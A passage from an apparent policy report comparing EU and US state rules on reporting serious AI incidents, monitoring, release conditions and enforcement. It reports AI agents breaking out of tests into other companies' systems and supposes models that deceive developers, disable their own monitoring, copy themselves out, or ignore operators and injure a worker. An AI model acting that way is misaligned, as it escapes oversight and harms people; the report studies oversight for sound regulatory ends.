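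The AI Office's fines cover more breaches than the national ones. For national fines, the Act sets a cap of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower), but only for breaches of certain listed articles. Article 73 is not on the list, so a vendor that reports a serious incident to the national authority late, or not at all, faces whatever penalty that member state's law provides. The deployer's duties are on the list, so an employer that fails to tell the vendor about a serious incident risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The AI Office can apply the 3% maximum to a breach of any article, including a late report. It can also impose a penalty for each day that a company ignores its orders, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

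The procedure is not yet final. In October 2026 the Commission consulted on rules for these cases, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year. The Office has five years to impose a fine, and under the draft, as Rijo describes it, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters for incidents because the best evidence will often come from a customer who depends on the company under investigation. Members of the public can also complain to the Office through an online tool that Gao describes.

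### Where other reporting laws apply

Article 73 of the AI Act narrows the reporting duty for several industries that already had to report incidents. Under the Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. If software misreads a scan and the patient dies, the maker reports the death under the medical device rules. Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73. For lifts and toys, a company may have to report the same event twice.

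Article 73 requires providers of Annex III systems to report only breaches of rights if they have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The European Commission applies this limit to all AI systems that run water, gas, electricity, heating, road traffic or digital infrastructure, because the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive already cover those sectors. Both directives require a first notice within 24 hours, which is faster than Article 73 requires.

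The Commission's reading goes further than the Act seems to allow. Article 73 exempts providers that have their own equivalent duties, but the two directives mainly bind the companies that run essential services. A waterworks, for example, has to report a failure of its control software, but the small firm that wrote the software may have no such duty. If the Commission's reading stands, the firm would not have to report to the authority that could order a correction for all its other customers, and the two-day limit for infrastructure would rarely apply to the systems that run infrastructure. An earlier passage in the draft supports the opposite reading: a provider that learns that a customer has reported an irreversible disruption under NIS2 should treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act.

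Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If attackers break into a vendor's high-risk software, the vendor could have to report under both these rules and Article 73, with different deadlines and recipients. In its draft, the Commission promised to explain later how the laws fit together.

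### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and companies could comment until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, though it became much less urgent when the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. After the postponement, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

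Industry's main complaint is that the Act's definition of a serious incident is vague. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism of its undefined terms, because companies can't easily build a reporting procedure around them. The draft partly addresses this with its lists and its 5% figure. It is also unfinished, with placeholders for some examples and a sentence about outside assessors that breaks off in the middle.

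More importantly, the draft repeats the words "becomes aware" without defining them, even though every outer time limit for reporting in Article 73 runs from that moment. Latvijas Banka lists awareness among the things the draft explains, but the text contains no such explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose an ambulance service uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The vendor put the software on the market in early 2028, so the Act applies in full. On 6 March a man calls with chest pain and describes it in an unusual way. The software ranks the call as minor, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and he dies.

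| Date in 2028 | Event | Report due if awareness begins here |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The caller dies | 16 March |
| 4 April | The service's monthly review of deaths picks out the long wait, and a reviewer suspects the software | 14 April |
| 18 April | The logs confirm that the software ranked the call wrongly | 28 April |
| 19 April | The service informs the provider | 29 April |
| 28 April | The provider reproduces the fault and reports it | 8 May |
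| 5 May | The authority's seven days end; it has the provider warn other customers and begins an evaluation | |
| 2 June | The authority concludes that the software does not comply, and asks the provider for its response | |
| 19 June | The authority orders a correction | |
| 10 July | The 15 working days for the correction end | |

The provider's report of 28 April is 43 days late, two weeks late or on time, depending on what "becomes aware" means. The service knew of the death on the first day, but nobody there knew that the AI system had contributed to it, and a death is a serious incident only if the system contributed. A provider could go further and say it became aware only when its own engineers had reproduced the fault, which would give a company more time to report if it investigated more slowly.

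The stricter rule for deaths helps somewhat. When someone has died, suspicion is enough to require an immediate report, and a reviewer suspected the software on 4 April. But the provider, which has to send the report, heard nothing for another 15 days. The ambulance service should have stopped using the software and told the provider once the reviewer suspected it, but a service may well hesitate to switch off its dispatch software on the basis of one reviewer's suspicion.

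The gap between 2 June and 19 June exists because the market surveillance regulation generally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority issues an order, although the authority can skip this step in an emergency. A competent provider would not wait for the order, since its duty to correct the fault has already begun. If it hosts the software, it could correct it on 28 April, after a message to the authority. The formal powers matter mostly when a provider disputes the fault or delays correcting it.

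The six weeks before the provider heard anything are harder to shorten. The American study of late device reports left out the same kind of delay. The Commission's final guidance could address part of it by stating that awareness begins when anyone at the provider or the deployer first has information that points to the system, which here would be 4 April. That would not help with the four weeks before the review, when nobody at the ambulance service had yet looked at the call.

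## EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The monitoring duty in Article 72 of the AI Act works because a high-risk system has an intended purpose. Recruitment software is supposed to rank applicants, so its provider can measure how often it ranks them wrongly. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. It may write software, tutor children and answer questions about chest pain, so its provider couldn't list every error worth counting. The provider also often doesn't know what other companies have built on the model.

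The Act therefore regulates these models separately. Its strictest duties for them apply to models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread through the products built on it, and significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or the harm it could do. Reach can thus help put a model in the strictest class, but the Act does not limit how many people such a model may reach.

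These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and are the only part of the EU's monitoring and incident rules that already binds companies.

### A duty to report, without a number of days

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

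Unlike Article 73, Article 55(1)(c) doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, so a provider that takes five weeks can argue that the delay was necessary. Providers also have little guidance on what to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to harm from an AI system, not from a model, and the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 explicitly does not cover Article 55(1)(c). The draft's thresholds, such as the 5% test for property damage, can therefore serve at most as an analogy.

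The reporting duty covers general chatbots, which Article 73 mostly does not. If a chatbot's advice contributes to someone's death and the underlying model is in the systemic-risk class, the model's provider must report the incident.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to report serious incidents also covers unreleased models. Recital 115 of the Act (SpringLex, 2024) refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, and most development happens before release. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a recital can't override an article. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026)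 that the case was reportable but that future ones may not be. This gap would be serious because developers can use their strongest models internally well before they sell them.

### What the Code of Practice adds on monitoring

Recital 114 gives post-market monitoring as one example of how providers should keep assessing systemic risks, though Article 55 does not mention it by name. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) provide the detail in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025.

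Under Article 72, a provider checks whether its system still meets the Act's requirements, while under the Code it checks whether it can still judge the model's systemic risks to be acceptable. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider any others it identifies. A decline in the quality of a model's legal advice would probably not count as a systemic risk, even if millions of people relied on that advice.

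The provider must gather information on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The Code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Another is monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought (the text it produces before it answers). Signatories must take the list into account, but no single method is compulsory.

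A provider that also sells products built on its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model in those products. To monitor the model in other companies' products, the provider relies largely on what those companies tell it.

The strongest part of the monitoring commitment is access for outside evaluators. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market and to any chains of thought. They must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing its refusals. The provider can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

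Article 72 gives outsiders no comparable access. But under the Code, the provider writes the criteria for selecting evaluators and initially decides how many are adequate. It also doesn't have to provide access to a model that meets the Code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

### The reporting deadlines

The Code supplies the numbers that Article 55 lacks.

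| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report under the Code | Limit under Article 73 for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

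These are outer limits, "save in exceptional circumstances". Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. An incident is reportable if the provider suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. This is clearer than Article 73, which leaves awareness undefined. However, a provider that looks less carefully still gets more time, because it becomes aware later. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies where they can report problems.

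The legal basis for the five-day deadline has a weakness. The Act's list of serious incidents does not include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. If a model breaks into a company's servers but damages nothing, its provider could argue that no serious incident has occurred and that it owes no report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies a related gap in that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

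The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, which may include data on near misses, can follow later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If a provider learns of a breach on 1 March, reports it on 6 March and resolves it on 20 April, an update is due by 3 April and the final report by 19 June. The provider must keep the records for at least five years.

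A near miss can oblige a signatory to review its risk assessment, even if it involved another company's similar model, but the signatory doesn't have to file a separate report on it. Article 73 doesn't require any such review after a near miss.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, its fields follow the Code's list. The law firm act legal notes that the Commission also made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may make a company's lawyers more willing to file early, when the cause is still uncertain. The AI Office could still investigate the events a report describes.

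### Conditions on release

Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that it sets itself in a Safety and Security Framework. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, these criteria consist of measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The assessment must include a safety margin. If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and assess it again before going ahead.

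This is a real condition on release, but the company both sets the criteria and judges whether it has met them. The AI Office does not have to approve the release. It receives the detailed Model Report "by the time" the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith. A provider that reports later must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead but not the full test results. Hundreds of millions of people could therefore use a popular model for three weeks before the AI Office has seen the complete evidence for its safety.

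The Code lists staged release only as an example of a possible safety measure. Its examples include limiting access to vetted users, "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", and not publishing the weights at first. A signatory can choose other measures and release the model to everyone at once.

Other provisions of the Code could support a staged release if a provider wanted one. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, and they may define those points by user access. The Model Report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A provider could, for example, promise to test again at every tenfold increase in users, but the Code doesn't require it to choose that trigger or to stop adding users while it tests.

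The Code is stricter about changes to a model already on the market. If a planned change would materially undermine the provider's safety case, the provider must complete a new assessment before releasing it. An update to ChatGPT that makes the model better at hacking should therefore need a new assessment, but one that only makes its tone less polite probably would not. The provider must also update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

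### Who signed, and what signing changes

Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

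A signatory may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, requires a provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI, but it must itself show that its methods are adequate.

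The Code is not law, even for signatories, and it states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Suppose a signatory reports a cybersecurity breach on the ninth day. It has broken a commitment, but it has broken the Act only if the breach was a serious incident and nine days was an undue delay. The Code's five-day deadline would be good evidence that the delay was undue. A company that never signed could more easily argue that the deadline doesn't apply to it, although the AI Office may well apply the same standard to everyone. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

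### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission can supervise and enforce these duties, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act when they need help with their own work. The Office also supervises some AI systems under Article 75(1a), which is a newer and separate role.

For the first year the duties applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Its powers began on 2 August 2026.

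| Article | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office an alert about a model | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel makes a reasoned request |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
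| 93 | The Commission can request measures to comply or reduce risk, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate"; measures to reduce risk require serious concerns from an evaluation |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the provider | The provider has broken the rules, or refused information, access or a requested measure, intentionally or through negligence |

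The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A provider that ignores an Article 93 request to withdraw its model risks the same fine as one that broke the rules in the first place. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the procedure, including how providers must give technical access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has the text.

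The Commission describes informal compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which those dialogues are not sufficient. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* shows that the Act also allows for a structured dialogue before any request for information.

Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can probably examine a few models properly, but is unlikely to manage every version that a dozen companies release.

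### What is public so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Office also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. The channel could help with incidents that the model's provider never hears about.

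In October the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. The requests concerned summer incidents in which the companies' agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

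The incident reports are confidential. The Act protects information that providers supply under Article 55, and the Code's commitment to publish summaries covers Frameworks and Model Reports but not incident reports. Outsiders learn that a report exists only if the company or a Commission spokesman mentions it.

Even then, the facts can be hard to establish. OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but sent no formal report on a separate incident involving the software registry RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that it had. The Next Web's version is supported by The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which quotes the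 Commission's spokesman on a report from OpenAI in the context of the wiki. The Commission would not give the date of that report, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

### Could the power to restrict a model impose a staged release?

The Act's text would probably let the Commission ask a provider to confine a model to vetted customers, then relax the limit in steps as evidence came in. The Act does not define what it means to "restrict the making available" of a model. The Code gives changes to licences and restrictions on use as examples, and a limit to vetted customers would fit the ordinary meaning of the words.

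A negotiated version seems more likely. Under Article 93, if a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider facing a recall might well offer a staged return to the market, and it would have less reason to challenge its own plan in court.

Timing is the main obstacle. Before restricting a model, the Commission would usually have to learn of the problem, ask questions, assess the answers, perhaps evaluate the model, and hear the provider. In December it was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer. A hosted model can reach its provider's existing users within days. A restriction imposed months later would limit further exposure, but it would come too late for a staged release, which is meant to reveal faults while only a small group is using the model.

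The Commission would have to act before a model's release to require staging from the first day. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the European Commission promises more capacity for this in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission should also have some warning, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But no provision makes a provider wait for an evaluation to finish before releasing a model, and a provider could cite the exemption for testing and development if the Commission tried to restrict a model that was not yet on the market.

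The Commission presents these measures as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Each restriction would also apply to only one provider's model, so competitors could go on offering similar models to everyone.

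## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reports but largely don't provide for action after a report. In the EU, a report can lead to an order to restrict or recall a model, although the Commission has not yet issued one. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws mostly cover events that kill or injure someone. Unlike Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, none of them imposes a general duty to monitor a model after release.

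### Who must report in California

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by training an existing model further.

A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face penalties. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without facing a penalty under the Act.

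The threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do, so as training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold may become as dangerous as one above it is today. The Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. For now, SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

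Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 would require someone to report such a worm only if it ran on a frontier model, and even then the duty would fall on the model's developer, who might not know about the worm.

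The developer may not hear about more ordinary failures either, because SB 53 does not require a hospital or bank that uses a frontier model to tell anyone when something goes wrong. The developer has to notice the problem itself or rely on the customer to report it voluntarily. In the EU, by contrast, the deployer of a high-risk system must inform the provider immediately of a serious incident.

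### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event, and all but one of them require actual harm.

| Event | Harm required before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm, probably on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
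| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The numbers in the second row come from the definition of a catastrophic risk, which also requires the model to have done one of three things in a single incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Information that anyone could have found elsewhere doesn't count, nor does a fall in a company's share price.

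Under these definitions, SB 53 requires no report if a foreign intelligence agency copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft. The injury requirement is awkward for stolen weights because a developer can't know on the day of the theft what the thieves will do with them. If the thieves later use the weights to hurt someone, it may be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

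The law probably also wouldn't cover a cyberattack by an AI agent that costs hospitals $400 million but injures no patients. It probably wouldn't cover most cases in which a chatbot's bad advice contributes to a death, because giving bad advice doesn't mean the developer has lost control of the model.

Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone gets hurt, which makes it the law's only provision for near misses. It applies only if the model deceived its developer, not a customer, and did so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption for tests makes sense, because a company that had to report every test that found deception would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the developer must also judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a developer that would rather not report can usually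 find grounds to doubt that it does.

### Fifteen days, and a short form

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act doesn't define discovery or explicitly require the developer to look for incidents. The EU's "becomes aware" wording has the same weakness, but California has no monitoring duty to make up for it.

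The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, so the state could learn that a model injured someone without ever finding out why. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for a root cause analysis and a final report.

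Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that developers use, which the office describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. This discretion is understandable, because an open form will attract many chatbot complaints unrelated to catastrophe, but it also means the office may not read a hospital's careful account of a dangerous failure.

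Large developers have a further duty that could indirectly require monitoring. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company commits in its framework to search its logs for misuse every week, or to release new models to a small group first, the state can penalise it for not doing so. But the company writes the framework itself, and the risk of penalties gives it a reason to promise as little as possible. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

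### Risks from models still inside the company

It is disputed whether the EU's reporting duty covers unreleased models, but SB 53 clearly covers some risks from models used only internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

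This summary requirement is the closest thing in SB 53 to continuous monitoring, and it could warn the state before an incident occurs. Its usefulness depends on how much a company assesses, because the Act requires a summary of "any" assessment without specifying how many a company must carry out or what they must cover. The developer's framework does have to describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If that framework commits the company to an assessment before each new internal model, the company would have assessments to summarize for the state.

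SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

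### Confidential reports and modest penalties

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures from California's public-records law. The Legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report might, for instance, describe a way around a model's safeguards that still works. This is a good reason to withhold details temporarily, but a weaker one for exempting whole reports with no time limit, as SB 53 does.

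Outsiders will have to rely on an annual report instead. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train frontier models that even the number of incidents could identify one of them, and the office may reveal very little. If the first report lists no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether nothing happened, whether the definition excluded what did happen, or whether somebody failed to report it.

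A large developer that fails to report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be 3%, or $600 million. A developer is more likely to fear the publicity of a lawsuit than the penalty.

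The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation first. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The criticism is fair, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or demand its records. In August 2026 even OpenAI called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

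### New York's shorter clock

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the state rewrote it in March 2026, before any of it took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that copies California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The new article omits the original's ban on releasing certain dangerous models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

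The most important difference from California is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets at 72 hours. The period starts when the developer makes a "determination" that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

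New York's "reasonable belief" test improves on California's "discovering" because it depends on what the company knew, not on what it chose to conclude. Suppose that on 4 March 2027 engineers find logs that would convince any reasonable reader that a model has repeatedly switched off its own monitoring and hidden the fact. A review committee reaches the same conclusion on 20 March. The company's report to New York is due on 7 March, counting from the discovery of the logs. In California, a company that dates its discovery from the committee's decision could wait until 4 April.

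New York's text joins the two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which one prevails. A company might argue that it had 72 hours from its committee's decision, which would move the deadline to 23 March. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost redundant. It also conflicts with the sponsor's explanation in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

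New York has also created an office to handle incident reports, while California gave the work to an existing emergency agency. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and developers fund it through fees. On 21 September, about three months before the law takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported DIGIT's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers must register there by 1 January.

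The office can also make rules, which may matter more than the reporting deadline. It could presumably specify what a useful incident report contains, or give examples of facts that establish a reasonable belief. Spangler reported that Hochul has suggested the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court, arguing that a transparency law doesn't authorise it.

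New York, like California, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. DIGIT has discretion to share them with other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that DIGIT share them through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states with no frontier AI law of their own, which might otherwise never learn of incidents that affect their residents.

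### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident and gives developers 72 hours to report one, starting only when they have learned enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, who can sue over a bad report.

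Its main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

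The audit partly addresses the complaint that nobody checks compliance, but it has two limits. The state normally sees only the redacted report, even on request. The audit also covers compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could still find unreported incidents when checking whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying them. Elsewhere the Act describes equivalent federal audits as covering incident reporting, so the legislators may well have believed that their own audit did too.

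From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the law's administrative costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. New York has a similar rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). This is formally a condition on release, but it doesn't concern the model's safety. The Illinois statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

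| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
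| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule that DIGIT accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule that the agency accepts |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Public access to incident reports | No | No | No |
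| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual report by the state | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Reporting under an equivalent federal rule | The state may accept it | The state may accept it, but must receive copies | The state accepts it if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits |

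### What a state can do with a report

Suppose a frontier model running a warehouse does not follow its operator's commands, keeps the machinery moving and injures a worker. The developer reports the incident within 72 hours, concludes that it was a freak accident and keeps selling the model.

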